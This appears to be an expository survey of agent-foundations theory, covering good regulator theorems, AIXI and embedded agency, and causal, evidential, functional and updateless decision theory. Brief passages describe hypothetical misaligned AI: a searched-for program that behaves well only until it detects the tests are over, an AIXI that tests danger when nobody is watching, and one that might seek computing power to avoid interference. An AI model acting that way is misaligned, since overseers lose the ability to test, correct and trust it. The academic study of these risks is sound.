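Kaelbling and colleagues had established that a belief state is enough for acting well. Nayebi adds that an agent needs at least the distinctions within the belief state that lead to opposite, confident bets. The tiger counter shows that the agent need not store any probabilities. Yes-or-no bets don't reveal exact probabilities, since an agent bets the same way whether it thinks a result is 60% or 90% likely. To recover the probability, the observer has to let the agent choose between the test and lotteries with various known chances of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, a perfect agent's choices determine the probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

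Even an exact transition function leaves some causal questions open. Suppose condensation on the window and cold air always occur together in the heated room. A controller can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is after each action. To predict what happens if somebody wipes the window dry, it must also know whether the condensation causes the cold or the reverse. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to changed mechanisms requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged world.

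Nayebi shows that transition probabilities also don't settle counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. A warm room stays warm with probability 0.7 if the controller waits and 0.9 if it heats. If it waited and the room stayed warm, the chance that the room would also have stayed warm with heating could be anywhere from 86% to 100%, depending on whether the same accidents make both actions fail. A perfect agent could succeed at every test goal without knowing the answer.

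### Models that an observer supplies

The results so far obtain a substantial model by testing an agent on many goals. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask what follows from success at a single task. The agent and its environment change in deterministic steps, and an observer wants their combined state to stay within a "good set". The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty subset $R$ of the good set is closed, meaning that a pair starting in $R$ never leaves it.

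The observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs. When the agent's internal state is $x$, its belief is the set of environmental states that $R$ pairs with $x$,

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}.$$

These beliefs only divide states into possible and impossible, without assigning probabilities. Virgo and colleagues prove that $R$ is closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and observation, the new belief includes every state that someone holding the old belief would still consider possible.

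Suppose a room's temperature rises by one degree each step if its thermostat is on and falls by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then switches off if the temperature is 21°C or more, and on otherwise. Once the room is at 20°C with the thermostat on, the system alternates between that state and 21°C with the thermostat off, so these two states form a closed set. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 20°C when it is on and at 21°C when it is off, and that it updates these beliefs correctly. Adding the state of 19°C with the thermostat on gives another closed set, in which "on" represents the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and nothing in the thermostat determines which interpretation is right.

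The theorem applies to every successful regulator, including very simple ones. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its only belief is that the door is in one of the states from which it will stay open, and this belief never needs updating. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial. They contrast it with a detective, who must update beliefs with each clue to solve the case. Their approach explains how simple robots can perform well with no apparent model, as Brooks had argued, without contradicting the theorem. But it also means that the statement "every good regulator has a model" is no longer very informative about any particular regulator.

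The two approaches also get the model from different sources. Virgo and colleagues' observer must know an environment in which the agent succeeds, and then attributes a model of that environment to the agent. The observer can attribute a very complicated model to the doorstop by imagining a complicated building around it. In Richens and colleagues' procedure, the observer needs only the lists of possible states and actions and the agent's responses to different goals. Two observers who follow it will get the same numbers, which could be inaccurate if the agent is wrong about the environment. Success at many goals therefore provides evidence of knowledge that success at one goal does not.

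### From knowledge to structure

Even so, recovering a model from a policy does not show that the agent uses one. Suppose an engineer works out the best first action for each bet about the heater and stores the answers in a table. A device that looks up its actions in this table would pass the tests. An observer could calculate from its choices that heating works 90% of the time, but the table does not contain that number, and the device never uses it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense.

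The theorem still implies that the information must be inside the agent in some form, because a neural network's policy depends on its weights and internal activity. But the information might be spread over thousands of separate responses to particular goals, and assembled into a model only by the observer's algorithm. To find out whether an agent has a model that it consults, researchers have to look inside it and change what they find. Arghal and colleagues' attempts to change a language model's moves in this way show how difficult this can be. Behavioural tests can also miss knowledge, because an agent with an excellent model may plan too badly to show it.

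Scott Garrabrant, John Wentworth and Alex Altair have worked on a more general version of this question, called the agent structure problem. The problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with a model of the world, a representation of a goal, and a search process that uses the model to find actions that achieve the goal. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that theorems about a regulator's inputs and outputs cannot settle this on their own. Such theorems may help define agent-like behaviour, but they are compatible with any internal structure that produces it.

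The standard counterexample is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible history. It can reproduce any agent's behaviour over a limited period, even a perfect planner's, but it contains no model, goal or search. Any theorem that derives structure from behaviour therefore needs a further assumption that rules out such tables.

A limit on size favours planners over tables when an agent faces many different goals. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a table covering them all would soon be too large to build. For a room with two visible states and two actions, the transition function takes only four numbers, and a short planning program could use them for every goal. When an agent faces only one goal, a limit on size may favour something simpler than a planner, such as the heater switch or the tiger counter. Even a short program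 that handles many goals might mix information about the world with its rules for choosing actions, rather than keep them in separate parts.

Another way to keep part of the intuition is to say that agent-like behaviour might imply agent-like structure somewhere in a system's history, even when the system itself has none. A huge table of excellent actions is very unlikely to arise by chance. Whoever filled it in needed to know how the world works, and probably had to search for good actions. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its design process. But evolution produced well-adapted behaviour without representing the world or any goal, so the process behind a system need not be built like an agent either.

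Wentworth calls such results "selection theorems". They start from a pressure that favours some systems over others, such as training, evolution or competition, and derive what internal structure the surviving systems must have. Nayebi's theorems are examples, and some cover more than world models. For instance, if an agent faces several kinds of situation that call for opposite bets on the same test, its memory must track which kind the agent is in. Nayebi compares the variables that track this to emotions, though the proof shows only that the memory must distinguish the situations.

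So far, these theorems have mostly concerned the world model, only one of the three parts in the agent structure problem. In Richens and colleagues' work, the observer supplies the goal, so the theorem cannot show that an agent has a goal of its own. It also does not show that the agent searches, because the table of answers passes the same tests without searching.

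## What fails when the ideal agent is part of the world it models?

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the opposite extreme from a lookup table. Its hypotheses cover every environment that a computer program could produce, and it plans by considering every possible sequence of actions and observations. It is also the purest example of a dualistic agent, so it is useful for studying what fails when an agent is part of its world.

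### How AIXI chooses

At each step $t$, AIXI sends the environment an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $x_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that embedded agents face, give its choice at step $k$ of a run of $m$ steps as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,x_1 r_1 \ldots x_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

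The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The last sum covers every program that would respond to these actions with these observations and rewards. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The bracket adds up future rewards. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the last step, averaging over possible observations and rewards and choosing the best action at each step.

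Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen of the heated room. Heating warms the room in the first program, which is 20 bits long, but has no effect in the second, which is 23 bits long. The first program has 8 times the weight of the second, so AIXI assigns a probability of 8/9 to heating warming the room. If AIXI turns on the heat and the room stays cold, it rules out the shorter program.

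Hutter also gives an equivalent form that handles chance more directly. AIXI's prediction is then a weighted average over environments $\nu$,

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$.

### How good AIXI is

Several theorems seem to show that AIXI is the best possible agent. In any environment among its hypotheses, it learns to predict the results of its actions with few total errors. It is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent gets more reward in one environment without getting less in another. It also gets the highest score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all these environments.

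These results are weaker than they sound. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that the Legg–Hutter result is unsurprising, because the measure uses the same weighted average that AIXI maximises. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Pareto optimality wouldn't make AIXI a safe driver, because a self-driving car designed with knowledge of roads can do better there and worse everywhere else. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy, including that of the robot that only twitches, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

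AIXI's behaviour also depends on the choice of $U$, because program lengths do. In pure prediction, a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors, since each error provides evidence that corrects the next prediction. But an agent that acts may never collect the evidence it needs. Leike and Hutter show this with a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as never heating, there is an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from the policy. For some choices of $U$, AIXI gives this environment a probability of about 0.91. Average reward lies between 0 and 1, so departing is worth at most about 0.09, and AIXI never heats as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 from waiting. While AIXI waits, the hypothesis that it is in this environment predicts the same percepts as its other hypotheses do on average, so no observation can weaken its belief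 in that hypothesis.

### Histories that a hypothesis leaves unfinished

AIXI maximises reward, but its method of learning and planning doesn't require this. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means that the first $n$ steps determine the utility of a history more and more precisely as $n$ grows. Without it, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ earns $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

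It is harder to decide how to value a history that a hypothesis leaves unfinished. Some programs print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. A hypothesis may therefore give the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a hypothesis a semimeasure. For example, if the only possible readings are "warm" and "cold", and a hypothesis gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a probability of 0.2 is missing.

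In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. Death is then the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward would not affect an ordinary reinforcement learner whose probabilities add up to 1, but it makes this kind of agent seek certain death instead of avoiding it.

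Wyeth and Hutter propose a different interpretation, in which the history continues but the hypothesis doesn't specify how. A cautious agent could then assume the worst possible continuation. The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that no percept arrives at that step or any later one. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$.

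| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

In the last column, the rewards after a break are still at least 1, because this environment's only rewards are 1 and 2. Action 2 then guarantees a total of 1 and adds 1/3 on average. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would give no reward, and the two columns would match.

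Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Under mild conditions, a program can approximate the pessimistic rule's values from below, which isn't always possible under the death interpretation. But this computational advantage is little reason for an agent to care about those values.

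### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters to show what AIXI leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed inputs and outputs, she is smaller than her world, and she is made of parts that she can examine and alter. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has a comparable theory for agents like Emmy.

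Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four overlapping areas. One of them, decision theory, concerns how Emmy can choose when her choice is another fact about the world. If she can prove that she will take a \$5 bill, then taking the \$10 bill next to it has probability 0, and the usual formula for its expected utility divides by zero.

The problem of embedded world models is how Emmy can represent a world that contains her and her representation of it. Suppose she has to map the final route of an unfinished road, and the builders will look at her map and build the road somewhere else. Any definite map she draws will be wrong, however much she knows about the builders.

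Robust delegation concerns how Emmy can hand a task to a more capable successor, or to her own future self, without being able to check everything it does. Her description of the goal will usually be imperfect, and strong optimisation exaggerates the imperfections. Suppose the options differ in true value by about 1, and each option's score is its true value plus or minus 10, with equal probability. A successor that picks the highest score from a long list will almost certainly pick an option whose score is 10 too high. It can correct for this with Bayes's rule, but only if its prior describes the errors accurately.

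Subsystem alignment concerns conflicts between Emmy's parts. Suppose she searches for a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a disaster. If she can't understand the code, she has to rely on tests, but some programs print 1s for a very long time before they print a 0. The longest such delay grows faster with program length than any computable function, so no computable rule for how long to test is enough for programs of every length. A program found by search might also have its own goals and behave well only until it detects that the tests are over.

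### The missing grain of truth

AIXI's learning guarantees assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Statisticians call this assumption realizability, and game theorists say that the prior has a grain of truth. The assumption is mild for a dualistic AIXI. Its hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that never decrease. This class includes every computable environment but does not cover AIXI's own behaviour.

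No program can compute AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the original version, with an infinite horizon, is not even limit computable, so no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. One obstacle is detecting exact ties between actions. An agent that only has to come within some $\varepsilon$ of the best value can be limit computable, but it still isn't computable. AIXI's hypotheses include a deterministic environment only if that environment is computable. AIXI is itself deterministic once a fixed rule breaks its ties, so no hypothesis reproduces its behaviour in general.

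AIXI can still learn some worlds that contain an AIXI. If it affects a room only through its chosen actions, the room's response to those actions may be computable, and AIXI can then learn it. Learning generally fails when what AIXI sees depends on an AIXI-like computation in some other way. For example, a second AIXI in the same room might also control the heater, or the first one's processor might give off heat in a pattern that depends on its calculations. The correct hypothesis would then have to include the behaviour of an AIXI, so it generally has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

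Making AIXI computable doesn't solve the problem. AIXItl, a bounded version, considers only programs up to length $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps, but it takes roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps itself. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, AIXItl takes about a billion steps to evaluate programs that each run for at most a thousand. Demski and Garrabrant's concern is therefore about size rather than computability, because AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent much larger than any world it considers.

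Some guarantees hold even without a grain of truth. If the prior gives a hypothesis a weight of 1/1024, the agent's total prediction loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits, whatever the truth is. AIXI therefore predicts nearly as well in the long run as any computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world. But its beliefs may never settle, and they may be badly wrong about hidden causes. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that a heater works 60% of the time and that it works 40% of the time, when the truth is 50%. Each success multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A lead of 18 successes over failures makes the agent over 99.9% sure of the first hypothesis, and a lead of 18 failures over successes makes it equally sure of the second. The lead wanders without limit in both directions, so the agent will be almost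 certain of each hypothesis infinitely often.

Known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to how well it predicts, all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. This assumption can be contradictory when there are several agents. If two players of rock-paper-scissors could each predict the other's move with certainty and play to beat it, both would win, which is impossible. Reflective oracles, the best-known solution, avoid such contradictions by making some answers random.

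### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions and percepts as a single history. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Let $\xi_J$ be a weighted average of all lower semicomputable semimeasures over complete histories $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

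$$\xi_J(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{\xi_J(h a_t e_t)}{\xi_J(h a_t)},$$

and chooses the actions that maximise expected reward under these predictions.

Unlike ordinary AIXI, joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, the heater works and the agent heats with probability 0.9. In the other, the heater is broken and the agent heats with probability 0.1. Ordinary AIXI assigns probability 0.5 to the heater working, whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI raises this to 0.9 if it heats, because heating is more likely under the first hypothesis. This makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision theorist.

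Joint AIXI still lacks a grain of truth, because it picks its actions by maximising and no hypothesis in $\xi_J$ describes that process. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about its actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

The negative result for joint AIXI concerns a very simple environment, in which each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of percepts falls to 0. Under ordinary AIXI, the probability of the whole series never falls below the prior weight of the copying environment, up to a constant factor, so its total surprise is bounded. The proof uses earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence, and it requires an uncomputable sequence of actions.

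The positive result requires rescaling the probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. Joint AIXI then learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's hypothesis class, as long as the percepts never stop. Its probability for the correct percept approaches 1 even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open. The theorem doesn't establish how quickly joint AIXI learns.

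The rescaled version succeeds in the copying environment too, so the probability of the wrong percept must fall to 0 even before rescaling. The original prediction repeatedly gives the correct percept a probability below 1 because Joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to there being no further percept. The damage depends partly on whether this missing probability means death or ignorance.

Neither result settles whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice, because it might never produce the adversary's sequences when it chooses its own actions. The common claim that embedding AIXI this way must fail therefore remains unproved. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant that turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging and updates the weights on percepts alone. Up to a constant factor, it gives every series of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI does,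 so the copying environment cannot defeat it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), agents also predict their own actions, but use reflective oracles to restore the grain of truth.

### The anvil problem

The best-known objection to AIXI is that a robot running an approximation of it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step, so it always plans as if it will go on choosing well. None of its hypotheses includes the anvil damaging the process that chooses its actions, though they can include the anvil changing its percepts. The probabilities it assigns to the next percept can also sum to less than one, and the shortfall can represent the end of all percepts.

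Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI, who suggests pointing a sensor at the robot's own circuits. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings but would not conclude that its future choices depend on those circuits. A person who sees others die can infer that they could die too, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is one of the agents it observes.

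The defender's better suggestion is to train AIXI with small punishments as it approaches danger. Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI what its trainers will punish, which may not include dangers they haven't noticed. AIXI might also learn that punishments stop when nobody is near the button, and then test whether the cliff is harmless. Still, AIXI generalises extremely well from examples, so training could prevent many accidents, though training is least reliable for dangers that give no warning.

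Surviving can lead AIXI to underestimate its risk of death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe one that is identical except that the agent never dies. If each step in the risky environment carries a 10% risk of death, surviving 20 steps cuts the odds that the agent is in that environment to about an eighth of what they were. This update is correct, and an outsider who watched the agent survive would make it too, but only the outsider could also learn from the agent's death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI eventually becomes certain that its actual course of action is safe, even when it isn't, so it can keep believing that jumping off a cliff is deadly only if it never jumps.

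Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, mentions a possible patch, which is to redefine how AIXI acts off-policy, meaning after a history that includes actions it wouldn't have chosen. Cole Wyeth worked this out in discussions with Hutter. Hutter had always maintained that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly managed to stay alive. (One reply is that people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, so human caution may not come from correct beliefs.)

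The usual off-policy rule accepts the recorded actions, even if the agent would not have chosen them, and continues optimally from there. Suppose AIXI decides to heat a cold room, but an engineer's magnet on its circuits changes the command to "wait". The record then contains "wait" followed by a cold room, which is what AIXI would expect, so it learns nothing about the magnet. Under Wyeth's rule, AIXI works out what it would have chosen at each step and uses that in place of the recorded action. The record now contains "heat" followed by a cold room and, if AIXI can see its own switch, an observation that the switch was set to "wait". The simplest explanation is that a magnet in that position interferes with heating.

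Wyeth proves that this works in general. Let $f$ be a rule by which something corrupts the agent's actions in an environment $\mu$, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment that results from treating the corruption as part of $\mu$. Then

$$V_\mu(\text{revised AIXI, corrupted by } f) = V_{\mu_f}(\text{ordinary AIXI}),$$

where $V$ is expected reward. The revised agent therefore deals with computable tampering as well as ordinary AIXI deals with any other feature of its environment. If engineers first tamper with its circuits in harmless ways, it can learn how physical events there alter its actions. It should then expect a falling anvil to alter them permanently, and avoid it, although it still can't represent its choices as the product of those circuits.

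This is a good answer to the anvil problem as usually stated, but it needs careful engineers and a very accurate approximation of AIXI. A real device would also make mistakes. With more computing power, it might find better choices for past steps and wrongly attribute its original choices to tampering. It could then conclude that acquiring computing power protects it from interference. Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen.

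## How should an agent evaluate actions it will not take?

Wyeth's rule concerns actions that AIXI would not have chosen. AIXI can easily predict the results of such actions because its hypotheses are functions from actions to percepts, defined even for actions it never takes. An agent inside a deterministic world has no such function to consult. Its code and circumstances determine the one action it will take, so to compare heating with waiting, it has to work out what would happen if it did something it will not do.

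Demski and Garrabrant point out that comparing actions is easy for whoever invents the problem. The inventor can replace one agent with another that acts differently and see which does better. But this requires dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings, which is most of the difficulty. The agent has to make that division while being part of the world, and decision theorists disagree about how.

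### Causes and evidence

The two standard theories differ in how they use the supposition "I take action $a$". Let $V$ be the utility of the outcome and $x$ what the agent has observed. In the formulation of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses

$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{obs}=x,\ \text{act}=a],$$

and an agent that follows causal decision theory chooses

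$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{obs}=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{act}=a)].$$

The evidential agent applies Bayes's rule as if it had just learned that it took action $a$. Jeffrey's utilities for propositions have this form. The causal agent uses Judea Pearl's *do* operator, which sets the action to $a$, recalculates everything the action causes, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The two agents agree about the heated room because everything there that correlates with the controller's action is caused by it. They can disagree when the world also contains a copy of the agent or someone who can predict what it will do.

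In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its near-copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The payoffs are symmetric, and the agent's are as follows.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability $q$, whichever choice that is. For the evidential agent, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$, so it cooperates when $q$ is above 5/7, about 0.71. The causal agent assigns a probability $p$ to the twin cooperating that does not depend on its own action. Cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$, which is always higher, so the causal agent defects even if it is certain that the twin will make the same choice.

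The best argument for defecting is that the twin's choice doesn't depend causally on the agent's. Defecting gains the agent 2 if the twin cooperates and 1 if the twin defects. An agent that cooperates therefore knows that a specific alternative, defecting, would have left it better off. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls the principle that forbids such choices "Could-Have-Done-Better".

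The best argument for cooperating is that cooperators end up with more. If $q$ is 0.9, they average 2.7 and defectors average 1.4. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that some situations reward irrational people, and that the reward doesn't make them rational. Schwarz discusses Arif Ahmed's answer, which is that whatever supports the could-have-done-better principle for single choices also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, and that causal agents appear to violate the second principle. Schwarz considers this a serious puzzle. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he discusses two 2021 papers that raise similar problems for causal decision theory.

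The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher David Lewis showed has the same structure. A transparent box holds \$1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put \$1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The evidential agent values taking only the opaque box at \$990,000 and taking both at \$11,000. The causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the opaque box.

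Evidential reasoning looks worse in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing to prevent the cancer. One defence is that the agent can already feel the desire to smoke, and once it takes that desire into account, smoking provides no further evidence of the lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following this repaired theory also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

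They also point out that even a causal agent treats the two problems differently. Before the prediction, it would bind itself to take only one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill that box. It would not bind itself to avoid smoking, because that promise would have no effect on the lesion.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, builds on this difference. The agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result:

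$$\arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)],$$

where $P$ is the agent's probability distribution and $G$ is a graph of what depends on what. The agent intervenes on the result of its own calculation rather than on its physical movement. Anything else that runs the same calculation then changes too. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. If somebody supposes that the sum came out differently, they should suppose that both displays would change. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

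The theory thus falls between the other two. Suppose the twin matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, for one of two reasons.

| Why the twin matches | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs the same program, with a fault that reverses its output 10% of the time | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| A shared upbringing inclines both to the same choice | defect | cooperate | defect |

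Updateless decision theory is older and takes a similar approach. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines the world as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. The agent chooses the output that makes the whole program turn out best. It never rules out possibilities by Bayes's rule. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a choice among complete mappings $f$ from inputs to outputs,

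$$f^* \in \arg\max_f \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $M(f,E)$ is the probability of history $E$ if the agent implements $f$. On receiving input $X$, the agent returns $f^*(X)$. This is the same kind of choice as picking a policy in a POMDP, except that the environment may respond to the mapping itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formulate their theory in terms of policies, so the two theories are very close.

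Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it gives the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying has an expected value of $\frac{1}{2}(10{,}000 - 100) = 4{,}950$ dollars. The policy is worth adopting as long as it raises the chance of the prize on tails by more than one percentage point. But once the coin has landed heads, paying loses \$100. Causal and evidential agents would both agree to the arrangement beforehand but refuse to pay after seeing heads, whereas the updateless agent would pay.

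Demski and Garrabrant give a less exotic example. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Showing a low card reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows she shows low cards, he will be certain that a hidden card is high, so she loses \$1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. Never showing the card keeps Bob at $p = \frac{1}{2}$ and costs her 25 cents. An updateless agent can keep a low card hidden, whereas an agent that reconsiders after seeing the card would show it to avoid the loss.

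In both examples, the agent lets a card or a coin side that did not come up affect what it does now. This violates decision-tree separability, the principle behind the money-pump arguments. The theory also requires the agent's prior to cover every situation in advance. Demski and Garrabrant consider this a deep problem for an embedded agent, because the agent will think of possibilities that its earlier self had not.

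### Objections to functional decision theory

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill describes an agent that must choose between two boxes. Taking the right-hand one costs \$100. The left-hand one is free, but it contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and has left a note saying that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory requires the agent to take the left-hand box and burn to death. MacAskill objects that when an agent knows exactly what each option will bring, it should take the better one.

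A defender can reply that the disposition to go left is excellent because it saves \$100 in nearly every case and leads to disaster only once in $10^{24}$. At those odds, it's worth having unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. This is a good reason for a designer to build such an agent, but not obviously a reason for the person holding the note to pick up the bomb. MacAskill notes that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between evaluating acts and evaluating the agents who perform them, and much of the dispute seems to come from this.

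Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* also questions whether these agents do better. An agent that refuses to pay blackmailers may receive fewer threats, but once it has received one, it would do better to pay \$1 than to be ruined. In another case, someone is deciding whether to have children, knowing that children would make them miserable. They believe their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, they would probably not exist, so it requires them to have children and be miserable. Schwarz would rather build a causal agent with different desires. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, the table's entries become 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one cooperates and 2 for mutual defection, and cooperating is better whatever the other does. Changing the agent's desires in this way would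 not help in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem almost never arises.

The mix of agents in the population also matters. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* mentions a group of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, where nobody can tell which is which. If the group is 90% updateless and pairs play the dilemma above, the updateless agents do best by all cooperating, which earns them an average of 2.7, while the causal agents defect and average 4.6.

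A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to draw the graph $G$. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this may be the theory's largest open problem. MacAskill argues that it leaves the theory's recommendations undetermined even in the cases used to support it. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, without copying anyone's reasoning. One can also imagine a series of predictors ranging from a lesion to a full simulation of the agent, and the recommendation must suddenly change somewhere along it. It is also unclear when two machines run the same computation. If a foreign calculator puts a minus sign before every positive answer, it might be computing something else or just using different notation.

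Schwarz adds that the supposition is mathematically false. If the function in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, or full, or contain a round square.

### The five-and-ten problem

A simple example shows how this can lead an agent to choose badly. The agent is a program that can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and it knows its own code and the code of its world. Let $A$ be the agent's choice and $U$ the money it receives. The world's code sets $U$ equal to $A$. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if $A=5$ then $U=x$, and if $A=10$ then $U=y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.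 Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent always takes the five if the search is long enough.

The explanation relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also describe programs and proofs, by encoding them as numbers. Write $\Box P$ for the statement that $P$ has a proof in PA. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement $P$,

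$$\text{if PA proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

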